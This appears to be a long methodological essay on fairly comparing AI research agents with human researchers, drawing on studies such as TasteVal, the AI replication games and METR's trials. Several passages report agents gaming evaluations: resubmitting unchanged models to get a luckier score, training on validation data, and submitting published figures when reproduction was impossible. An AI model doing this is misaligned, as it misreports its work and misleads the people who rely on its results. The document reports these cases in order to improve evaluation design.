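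### Time to learn the code and the literature

METR's comparison shows that researchers can be at a large disadvantage when they start on unfamiliar work. Study designers can reduce this disadvantage with a guided tour of the codebase, a practice task or paid reading time before timing begins, as Jaffe and Sherburn gave their 24 experts.

Even a little practice would remove some errors. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If a researcher spends half of a 12-minute attempt on the instructions, an agent that takes 4 minutes looks three times as fast when it is only 1.5 times as fast at the work. The contractors also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of technical details they had forgotten.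 That time belongs in the measurement, because people forget things in normal work too.

*SciPredict* used a design that can show how much preparation helps. Participants and models answered the questions once, then again after receiving background information. Some of the gain between rounds may come from having a second try. For a research task that takes days, a second attempt would be almost meaningless, so the designer could instead give the preparation to a random half of the participants.

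Whether preparation should count towards a researcher's time depends on how often she would use what she learned. Suppose it takes 75 minutes to learn a codebase and 5 minutes to fix each issue after that. A researcher who fixes one issue has spent 80 minutes, and an agent that needs 15 minutes per issue is over five times as fast. If she fixes 15 issues, her average is 10 minutes per issue and the agent is slower. A study should record preparation time separately and report the comparison with and without it, unless its claim is only about one-off jobs.

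### Published results in place of participants

Some studies recruit nobody and use published results as the human baseline. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) did this with five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. It kept each paper's data, scoring scripts and older comparison methods but removed the new method, so the agent had to invent its own. The older methods serve as a lower bound on human performance, and each paper's published result serves as a "soft upper bound", soft because an agent can exceed it.

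An agent running on GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in only one of 15 runs. Newer models may well do better, but the scores also show how easily a published baseline can mislead. On a task that involved teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, one of the older methods supplied to the agent already had an accuracy of 86.8%. The agent's best run reached only 80.4%, so it would have done better by returning that method unchanged, as Garikaparthi and colleagues point out. Yet 80.4% looks close to human performance when expressed as 91% of the 88.0% achieved by the published human method. A more informative scale puts the older method at 0 and the published one at 1, which gives the agent a score of about −5.

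The single success is also less clear-cut, because the agent beat the published result only when the task's two main measures were averaged. It scored 0.589 on one measure, above the published 0.463, but 0.525 on the other, below both the published 0.602 and the older method.

The comparison disadvantages the agent in some ways and favors it in others. The agent had 12 hours and $10 of model credit to match papers that were selected for their excellence and whose authors could work until they were satisfied. An agent that falls short of those papers may still do better than a typical researcher with 12 hours. But the agent did not have to find the problem, assemble the data or decide how to measure success.

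*ScientistTwo* gives its agents a much bigger head start. Google's system receives the problem specification and code of an accepted paper, identifies the limitations of the paper's method and searches for a method that scores higher. It improved on 86 of 107 papers, but it started from the human authors' finished work. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large improvements account for much of the average.

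Another experiment in the same paper shows why beating a published result is weak evidence of being the better researcher. On a text-processing problem, ScientistTwo improved on the human method by 10.9%. Starting from its own new method, it improved on that by 9.6%, and then by a further 8.2%. The same system produced all three improvements, so the later gains reflect the advantage of starting from an existing method, not greater research ability. The human researchers never had the chance to improve on their own published method.

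The speed claim has even less support. *ScientistTwo* describes its average of two to three days per problem, at a cost of $3,765, as significantly faster than human researchers, but gives no human time for comparison. The original authors were also not working against a time limit. A fair test would give specialists the same papers and code, the same three days and the same instruction to beat the published score. The system improved 80% of the papers, which would be impressive if the specialists improved 60% but not if they improved 95%.

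Asking experts to estimate how long a task would take is cheaper still, but also unreliable. In *APEX-Agents*, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours for tasks that took other experts 1.37 hours, which is 24% too high. (The paper gives the error as 33%, apparently because it used the 1.82-hour average estimate for the whole benchmark.) On the short SWE-bench issues, contractors took far longer than estimated. Because estimates can be too high or too low, no standard correction will fix them, but timing people on a sample of the tasks would at least show the direction of the error.

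### The typical, the best or the project-owning researcher

A comparison with typical researchers suits questions about ordinary work, such as whether a laboratory could give an agent a job it would otherwise give to a new doctoral student. The study needs enough typical researchers to estimate their median performance. It can't support the claim that agents surpass human ability, since an agent that beats the median may still do worse than many people in the group.

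That stronger claim requires a comparison with the best human researchers. The designer should recruit people with a record of excellent work on the exact topic, prepare them well and pay them enough to care. The study must report how many people it tried, because the best of two available contractors is a much weaker opponent than the best of twenty leading specialists. An agent that loses to the best specialist can still be useful, because most projects don't have that person on the staff.

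The project's owner is the right comparison when the decision is whether to delegate work she would otherwise do. Giving her an unfamiliar project to make things equal would remove her advantage in context, which the study needs to measure. But the comparison has to include the time she spends checking the agent's work, because even an instant agent may not save her time once checking is counted. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each solution. Suppose an agent attempts five-minute issues instantly and succeeds half the time. The maintainer spends 3.5 minutes checking every attempt and 5 minutes redoing each failed one, for an average of 6 minutes per issue, compared with 5 if she did them all herself. Easier issues generally took less time to check, so the real loss might be smaller or disappear.

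Owners are hard to recruit for an artificial study, and they can't be timed on a problem they have already solved. METR avoided both difficulties by having the maintainers work on real issues that they needed to resolve anyway, then giving the same issues to the contractors and agents. Other laboratories could do the same with new analyses or experiments, as long as they save a copy of the project before the owner starts and keep her solution away from everyone else.

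## Giving both sides the same environment

Differences in working conditions can decide whether an agent outperforms a researcher, even when the researcher is skilled and well prepared. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

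### What has to match

Designers can check most of the environment before anyone starts work. Nine conditions are worth checking because a difference in any of them could give one side an advantage.

| Condition | What should match | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Goal, rules, scoring and deadline | Compare the agent's full prompt with everything the researchers read or hear |
| Starting files | Code, documents and earlier results | Compare file checksums before each attempt |
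| Data | Training data, and which data stay hidden | Try to open the hidden data from both sides' accounts |
| Hardware | Processors, memory and waiting times | Time one standard job on each machine |
| Internet access | Sites that each side can reach | Load the same list of pages from both environments |
| Feedback on progress | Scores, with the same detail and delay | Submit an identical file from each side |
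| Scored submissions | Maximum number, and the rule for choosing the final one | Count submissions in the logs |
| Help from organisers | Questions answered and faults repaired | Log every message and repair |
| Stopping early | Permission to stop, and what it costs | Record the unused budget and the reason for stopping |

A good overall check is to swap the two sides' setups. A colleague who won't take part in the study attempts a practice task with the agent's prompt, files and tools, and an agent attempts it with what the researchers will get. The colleague will soon notice if the prompt omits something that the researchers hear at a briefing. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend piloting the human side and asking participants about their equipment, since screen size can affect performance. Some differences will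 remain, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report them.

The number of scored submissions matters because scores are noisy. Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,601 of their agents' methods and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The best of several scores for the same model is biased upwards, which gives an advantage over a researcher who submits only once. Designers can largely remove this bias by showing both sides their scores on one set of data and taking the final result from another.

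Conditions that look like conveniences can also affect results. Chen and colleagues' agents shared their results on a forum, while each human researcher submitted ideas separately. In a test on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 17.1% without the forum. Removing a literature survey that other agents had prepared lowered the result by nearly nine points, but removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so these figures are only suggestive, but matching access to a forum might matter more than matching internet access.

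Permission to stop early affects both speed and quality. An agent that can stop at any time may look fast because it submitted unfinished work, and a researcher on a flat fee also has a reason to submit early. The designer can require both sides to use the whole budget or let both stop when they choose. Requiring the whole budget gives a cleaner comparison of quality, but the study then can't show when either side would have considered the work good enough.

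### Where identical conditions are unfair

If the designer gives human researchers the same interface as the agent, a window that accepts typed commands and returns text, a person who normally reads charts on two screens will lose time on every result. The opposite mistake is to run the agent in an untested scaffold. METR's (2024) guidelines for testing agents list several faults that people would never encounter. A website may block the agent because it behaves like a bot, an interactive session may expire while the agent waits for its model to become available, or the task may depend on information that people had and the agent did not.

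*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the different constraints on each side. A designer can put humanlike limits on the machine, put machinelike limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. The weaker side may still fail after such allowances. Psychologists taught a chimpanzee sign language in case only its vocal tract prevented it from speaking. It still failed to learn the grammar, which made the evidence for a difference between chimpanzees and children more convincing.

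Firestone wants to know whether people and machines share the same underlying abilities, mainly in recognising images. A study of research speed and quality has a different purpose and shouldn't remove every limit. In ordinary projects too, people get tired and agents lose track of information from earlier in a long task. Cowley and colleagues suggest reducing fatigue unless the study is about tiring work, which a research project lasting several days surely is.

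A workable rule is to remove obstacles that exist only because of the study and keep those that would also slow down real work. Researchers would get their usual editor and charts, and the agent would get a scaffold that works, but neither side would get extra time for being tired or forgetful.

### How TasteVal matched its experts and models

Jaffe and Sherburn worked hard on these problems when they designed TasteVal, which measures only how well a participant designs experiments and interprets the results when someone else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight machine-learning tasks, spending about 30 hours on each, and have kept them private to avoid contamination. For each task, a person first tried to cheat and then solved it properly. Jaffe and Sherburn also published a task that the study did not use, in which the participant chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a pool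 of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts text well in all nine.

Each expert or model described an experiment in words, and a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The participant then proposed another experiment. Both sides used the same coding agent, and it had no instruction to treat them differently. Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell it whether a person or a model had sent the request, though the writing style might have given it a clue.

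Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever came first. Only time when the processor was busy counted towards the 40 hours, so participants could stop to read and think without using up that budget. They saw each submission's score on validation data, but the final result came from test data they never saw. The rules required them to use the entire computing budget, so nobody could gain by stopping early.

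The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each task. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. They knew only roughly what the problem would be, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The 20 models had six runs per task, with no separate reading period, though they could search the web during a run. The extra reading probably made the experts harder to beat, which makes a model's win more convincing. But one expert could have read for four times as long as another, so reporting reading times alongside scores would be useful.

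Two AI models monitored what passed between the participant and the coding agent. One rejected proposals that dictated code or were so vague that they left research decisions to the coding agent. In a trial, its decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's on all 30 proposals. The other monitor rejected reports that revealed test scores or suggested what to try next. Every chart in a report came with a table of its data so that both people and models could read it easily.

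The same rules still affected the two sides differently. In the best expert attempts, participants proposed an average of about 49 experiments and had 5.6 rejected, while Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and had 0.5 rejected. Three quarters of the rejections across the experts' attempts were for missing details. Rejections probably did little harm to the experts' scores, because a rejection used no computing time and no expert reached the 120-hour limit. But the experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in their last ten computing hours than in their first ten. They were evidently learning how to write for the coding agent, which they could have learned on a practice task before the timed work began.

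Experts also made more use of a service that answered questions about the coding agent's progress. All 24 experts used it, asking a median of 28 questions each. Only 69% of model runs used it, with a median of four questions among those that did. Giving both sides equal access was better than limiting each to four questions, which would have mostly restricted the experts.

After each run, an auditing agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts and logs for submissions that had broken the rules to get a better score. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every flagged submission by hand and discarded the confirmed violations. If that removed a participant's final submission, they used the remaining one with the best validation score. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which accounted for a third of all violations. The auditor flagged no final submissions from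 the best expert attempts or the four strongest models, but it flagged final submissions in 10% of one weaker model's runs.

Checking the flags by hand protects participants from false accusations, but it doesn't catch violations the auditor missed. Jaffe and Sherburn could estimate how many the auditor missed by also checking a random sample of unflagged submissions. This would be especially worthwhile because the auditor ran on the same model as the top-scoring participant.

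### What TasteVal's two checks can and cannot show

Taking the coding away from participants might have made them look worse at designing experiments, since they could no longer see the code or every log. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself, with the same budgets and six runs on each of the eight tasks. They measured its compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. The multiplier was 0.80 when the model did the whole job and 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent.

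This is reassuring but imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two results runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so splitting the work could have reduced the model's efficiency by almost a third or increased it by two thirds. The end-to-end agent did about three times as many training runs but made only half as many scored submissions. It also used a higher reasoning setting than the coding agent, so the split was not the only thing that changed.

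More importantly, no expert worked end to end. A researcher who is used to spotting problems in her own logs may lose more from the split than a model does, or she may gain more because someone else writes the code. The check gives no sign that the split held back Opus 4.8, but it can't show whether the split held back the experts or which side would have won if both had done their own coding.

In the second check, Jaffe and Sherburn removed feedback from four of the tasks by hiding the validation data, the scores and the scoring method, leaving only a modified problem description. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted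 the real scores badly.

Performance roughly halved, but with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts also never attempted these versions, so the new multipliers compare models that had no metric with experts who had one. If hiding the metric had doubled the computing time experts needed, Opus 5.0's multiplier would be about 1.08, almost what it was before. If experts had needed only 20% more time, it would be about 0.65. The result is some evidence that models depend on clear feedback, but not that they depend on it more than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the new multipliers as a lower bound on how the models would compare with experts who faced the same conditions.

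### Separating ideas from execution

TasteVal separated ideas from execution for both humans and agents, while Chen and colleagues did so only for the humans. Their human researchers filled in a form describing how to train the model and where the data would come from, under the same restrictions on data and methods as the agents. A second expert reviewed each of the 30 ideas and could ask for corrections. The study team then carried out each accepted idea as written, training the model three times to average out some of the noise. The agents carried out their own ideas and could revise them.

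The scoring made a second try especially valuable. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. For example, a method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. If a small adjustment then closes 10% of the gap on the third, the score rises to 25%. A method also scored zero if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults the researchers worked on, none of their ideas scored above zero. An agent could fix the problem and try again, but a researcher never found out about it.

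On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap through repeated testing, while human researchers closed 20%. Yet the best human idea and the best agent method shared the same core, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The researcher's proposal described its settings as starting values to tune, but the researcher had no scores to tune them against. Some of the difference may come from the agent's additions, and some from the chance to test and adjust.

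Chen and colleagues also gave agents the human ideas as starting points. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The source of the first idea seems to have mattered little once agents could revise. This doesn't show that the human and agent ideas were equally good, because the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

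A closer comparison would have set the human ideas against each agent's first method, before the agent saw any scores. Neither side would have had feedback, so the quality of the ideas would have affected the results much more. Alternatively, the human researchers could have had a coding agent and the chance to revise, as TasteVal's experts did.

When both sides use the same coding agent, a good experimenter who codes slowly can still do well, and differences in programming skill don't obscure differences in judgment. But writing instructions for a coding agent is itself a skill, as the experts' early rejections showed. People also get ideas while working with code and data, and someone who sees only a report will miss some of them.

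The choice of coding agent could also favor some models. TasteVal's coding agent was a Claude model, as were several of its strongest participants, and Claude models might write instructions that another Claude model can follow more easily. The rejection figures show little sign of this, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had about as few proposals rejected as Opus 5.5. But the coding agent could still misunderstand a proposal that passed the monitor, so it would be worth repeating some runs with another company's coding agent.

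Even if the split were perfectly fair, TasteVal could show only who designs more efficient experiments. A laboratory deciding who should do a whole project also needs to know who can get the code working.

### Elicitation for agents, practice for people

Agents need preparation as well. Elicitation means adjusting an agent's prompts, scaffold and settings to get its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that research suggests elicitation can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of agents and concluded that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

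A more specialised scaffold isn't necessarily better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two scaffolds, made by Anthropic and OpenAI for their own models, with METR's defaults. Neither seemed to improve the models' time horizons. Designers therefore have to try several scaffolds on practice tasks instead of assuming the developer's own will be best.

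Jaffe and Sherburn say they did only limited elicitation, so their models might have done better with more. In one test, they did not let Opus 5.0 sit idle between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with computing time, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement.

METR's 2024 guidelines are useful for deciding which failures an evaluator may fix. Some failures have little to do with ability, such as when a scaffold accidentally cuts off the instructions, and evaluators can fix these even during the real test. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten runs, and three of the five failures have this cause. Its recorded success rate is 50%, but it succeeded in 71% of the runs in which it could read the whole task. Other failures reflect a real limit, such as misunderstanding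 a difficult concept. Evaluators can try to reduce these on practice tasks but must count any that remain in the test.

Some cases fall in between, such as an agent that checks its work so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere. METR lets evaluators either fix such problems when they appear in the test or work on them during practice and then count those that remain. A head-to-head study should choose one policy before the test starts. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not tried the full procedure when it published them.

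Those guidelines also serve a different purpose from a head-to-head study. METR wanted to know what a model might be capable of if someone stole or modified it, so it treats ethical refusals as problems to fix. A laboratory that wants the work done should count a refusal as a failure. Two of TasteVal's strongest models, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated those results as missing, which makes sense for measuring ability and made almost no difference to the scores. METR also lets evaluators count a run as a success if only a trivial fault stopped it. A comparison with people shouldn't do this unless it applies the same rule to the human researchers.

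The human equivalent of elicitation is training and practice. A researcher changes her habits after misusing a tool, much as engineers adjust a scaffold after watching an agent misuse one. A fair study would give both sides practice tasks that resemble the real ones and let each side continue until a new task reveals no further problems with the interface, up to a limit set in advance. It should also check whether the agent does much better on the practice tasks than on the real ones, which METR warns may mean the tuning overfitted it to the practice set.

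The two sides don't need equal hours of preparation, because one improvement to a scaffold helps every later run, while each researcher has to learn separately. If engineers spend 40 hours tuning a scaffold for 48 runs, that is less than an hour per run. Four hours of practice for each of 24 researchers comes to 96 hours. The totals alone would suggest that the study favoured the researchers, but four hours may be barely enough to learn an unfamiliar system. The study should report each side's preparation hours, both in total and per run or per researcher, and describe what each side practised on.

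Technical faults will still happen after the real tasks begin, and the two sides recover from them differently. An agent can start again with no memory of the failed run, but a researcher who restarts already knows what she tried, so it is usually fairer to pause her clock, repair the fault and let her carry on. For the agent, the designer can resume the run from a saved point or discard it and start a new one. Whoever decides whether a fault justifies intervening should not know the attempt's score, because it is easy to find a technical excuse for a disappointing run.

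## Which tools, including AI, the researchers may use

Even when agents and researchers work in the same environment, the study's designer has to decide whether the researchers may use AI. Matching the agent's tools exactly would mean giving each researcher a copy of the agent. Jaffe and Sherburn restricted their experts' use of AI in TasteVal, while *AppSci-Bench* allowed its human participants to use a coding assistant.

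Banning AI tools isolates human ability, but it tests a way of working that many researchers have abandoned. Someone who has coded with an AI assistant for two years may also be out of practice without one, so her unaided result may be worse than it would have been in 2022. Allowing AI is closer to normal work, but then the study compares the agent with a person and an AI together. If they do better than the agent, it is unclear how much the person contributed.

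### Three arms and what each contrast answers

A study can avoid choosing whether to allow AI by running three groups, or arms: researchers without AI, researchers with AI, and an agent with minimal guidance. If their average scores are H, T (for team) and A, then A − H shows whether the agent outperforms unaided researchers, T − H shows whether access to AI helps them, and T − A shows what researchers add to the agent.

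Suppose a researcher scores 50 without AI (H) and the agent scores 60 alone (A). If the researcher scores 75 with the agent (T), a laboratory should keep her and give her the agent. If T is 55, the agent improves her work but she makes its work worse, so the laboratory would get better results by letting the agent work alone. A study that didn't test researchers with the agent would report the same ten-point lead for the agent in both cases.

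The researchers with AI need the same model and scaffold as the agent arm. Otherwise T − A mixes what the person adds with the difference between two AI systems. If the budget covers only two arms, the choice of which to drop should depend on what the study is for. Showing that agents exceed human ability requires the unaided researchers, while deciding whether to hand next year's projects to agents requires researchers working with the AI they would actually have.

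### The AI replication games

Brodeur and colleagues ran all three arms in the trial reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven one-day events between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Participants received no pay, but all became co-authors regardless of how well they did.

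Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code. The 12 papers covered subjects such as housing discrimination and whether arrests deter terrorism. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose and carry out two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up. The organisers had already reproduced the chosen results. They picked papers with errors they knew about but had not made public, so that ChatGPT could not recall the errors.

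Human-only teams could not use any AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked, so this arm measures the effect of having access to ChatGPT, not of using it. AI-led teams could not read the paper, the code or the data, so they uploaded everything to ChatGPT and followed its guidance. If ChatGPT couldn't run the analysis, they could run the code it gave them on their own computers, fixing only things like file paths.

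| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
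| Carried out at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% |
| Carried out two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

AI-led teams did clearly worse on reproduction, speed, detection of major errors and robustness checks. The gap in speed is larger than it looks, because the times exclude the 22 AI-led teams that never reproduced their results. Human-only and AI-assisted teams differed clearly only in how many major errors they found. These are errors that could affect a paper's claims, such as a miscoded main variable. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error per team than human-only teams (95% interval: 0.3 to 1.7 fewer).

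There is only weak evidence for one obvious explanation, that people with ChatGPT trusted it and stopped looking. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), reported that AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors, but the published version reported the opposite. Human-only teams also found more minor errors on average than AI-assisted teams in the working paper (1.42 to 0.94), but fewer in the published version. Their lead on major errors appears in both versions, so it deserves more trust. Even so, the working paper found that lead only among teams using Stata, one of the two statistics programs in the trial, so it may depend on a handful of the papers the teams checked.

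Because the AI-led arm consisted of people, Brodeur and colleagues could randomly assign participants to all three arms, which is impossible when one arm is a real agent. But the arm's results also depend on the time and patience of the people who passed files and error messages back and forth. In later focus groups, AI-led participants described hallucinated reasoning and long debugging loops. The 37% rate, which the published paper calls autonomous, is therefore the success rate of ChatGPT working through a human go-between.

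The figure also reflects the AI available in 2024. Teams had GPT-4 at the start of the year and GPT-4o from June. A reasoning model, o1-preview, was available at the last three events but was little help because it couldn't process files. ChatGPT could run only Python, while the papers' code was in Stata or R. Brodeur and colleagues correctly call their figure a lower bound on what a purpose-built system could do.

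### What newer agents change

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and code from 54 papers and no human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, correctly reproduced every checked result for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, did so for 35.8%.

The Codex figure is similar to the 37% from 2024, but this doesn't show that agents failed to improve over those two years, because the papers and the number of results an agent had to get right were different. The setup may also matter. Codex with the same model solved 97.4% of the 39 reproduction tasks in Nadgir and colleagues' benchmark, but only 62.1% of the 221 tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues drew from their papers. They report that Codex did not consistently repair broken code in their testing environment.

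Alizadeh and colleagues also show why a study needs a rule on access to the original paper. Giving Claude Code the paper raised its accuracy across all tasks from 93.4% to 94.5%. But ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and on these its accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%. Agents that could see the published number tended to submit it instead of reporting that they couldn't reproduce it. A person could do the same, so a study that gives both sides the paper should check that each answer came from running the code.

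Nadgir and colleagues had five evaluators each attempt ten papers, five by hand and five with a current agent, Codex running GPT-5.4. Sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as those with Codex. That is probably an underestimate, because five of the 25 sessions by hand hit the three-hour limit and none of the Codex sessions did. The evaluators also co-wrote the paper, and the team did not verify whether the final answers were correct.

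In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the evaluator started the agent and it then did all the work. For this kind of task, the arm with a person and an AI has almost become an agent-only arm, so paying for both would add little information. This may not hold for finding errors in a paper's code, the task on which human-only teams had their clearest lead in 2024. Neither of the newer studies tested that task.

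### Enforcing a ban on AI

A study that bans AI has to define what counts as AI. Nadgir and colleagues prohibited chatbots, coding assistants and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, but allowed ordinary web searches. Without the rule on summaries, a researcher who looked up an error message could get AI help without asking for it. The study also needs a rule for code editors that suggest the next line.

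Brodeur and colleagues trusted the AI-led teams not to look at the papers and code. They collected the ChatGPT conversations of every team that was supposed to use it. These records can show how a team used ChatGPT, but not whether an AI-led participant glanced at the code or a human-only participant opened a chatbot on her phone. Participants had little reason to cheat, because co-authorship didn't depend on their results. A study that pays bonuses for quality gives its participants a reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

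A network filter on a study computer can block chatbots and coding assistants there, but not on the participant's phone. Screen recording catches whatever gets past the filter on that computer, if somebody watches the recordings. Software can do some of this work. Johnson, Matcheck and Santos (2024) used logs from exam-monitoring tools to study which internet resources students used after ChatGPT appeared. A supervised room is the most secure option and reasonable for one day, but hardly anyone would do a week's research in one. For longer projects, designers can combine recordings, random checks and a declaration at the end. Participants are more likely to answer honestly if admitting to AI use doesn't reduce their pay.

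Undeclared AI use turns the human-only arm into a mix of aided and unaided researchers. Suppose a task takes 10 hours without AI, 5 with it, and 4 for an agent alone. If 30% of the human-only arm secretly use AI, that arm's average falls to 8.5 hours. AI then seems to make people 1.7 times as fast, when the true figure is 2, and the agent seems 2.1 times as fast as an unaided researcher, when the true figure is 2.5. If AI makes people's work worse, secret use instead makes unaided researchers look worse than they are.

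If a share p of the no-AI arm uses AI anyway, and it changes their results by the typical amount, the measured difference between the two human arms is (1 − p) times the true one. With p at 0.3, the measured difference here is 3.5 hours, and dividing by 0.7 gives the true 5 hours. But the effect on rule-breakers is unlikely to be typical, since people probably turn to a chatbot when they are stuck. Excluding those who admit using AI makes the comparison worse, because it removes struggling researchers from one arm and leaves them in the other. The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned arm and report how many admitted using AI.

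### People who refuse to work without AI

Enforcement doesn't help if people won't accept a ban on AI. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes how such refusals undermined a study of software developers. METR's 2025 trial had found that AI slowed experienced developers down, although they believed it had sped them up. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, with 57 developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

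More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others submitted tasks but left some unfinished when METR forbade AI, and one finished none of the tasks where it was forbidden.

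Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 9 hours each and the other four to 3 hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If she withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment would measure a saving of 10%, from 60 hours to 54.

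In METR's raw results, AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

That is likely, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and those in the 2025 trial misjudged its effect on their own work. Some may withhold a task because it is tedious by hand, even if AI would save little time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, suggests how much selection could matter. The measured speedup was about 6% overall and rose to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favor high speedups. The true effect could still lie outside that range.

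Most head-to-head studies assign the tasks, so participants can't withhold the ones they would rather do with AI. METR lists a return to fixed tasks among its options, but people can still decline to join such studies or drop out of them. Brodeur and colleagues' advertisements told researchers that they would be randomly assigned to a human team, a "cyborg" team or a machine team. Anyone unwilling to work without AI could decline before assignment, which kept the arms comparable but may have made the participants less typical. If people quit after learning their arm, the arms are no longer comparable. A study should therefore report how many people declined because they might have to work without AI, and how many left each arm after assignment.

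METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Another option is to have each developer use AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to be selective about tasks, but METR expects this design to deter more of those who dislike working without AI and to make real effects harder to detect.

A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests reusing timings that people recorded before AI tools were common, as long as the tasks are not in the models' training data. Studies would then not need to recruit people to work without AI, and could measure AI's work by the hours an unassisted engineer would have needed in 2022. This method doesn't work for new research questions, because nobody was timed on them in 2022.

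### AI also changes which tasks people choose

Participants who accept every rule may still do different work once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. A document and a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) each take her an hour, and she completes four of each a day. When AI halves the time a pull request takes, she switches to four documents and eight pull requests a day.

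The work she used to do in a day would now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. The work she now does in a day would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 50%. The value of her work rises by a percentage between these two. If its value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The gap between the figures widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks.

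This ordering holds if people know where AI helps and choose their tasks to get the most value from their time. METR warns that mistaken beliefs about AI could reverse it in practice. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about how people value different combinations of work. METR's economists accept that they simplified, but reply that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

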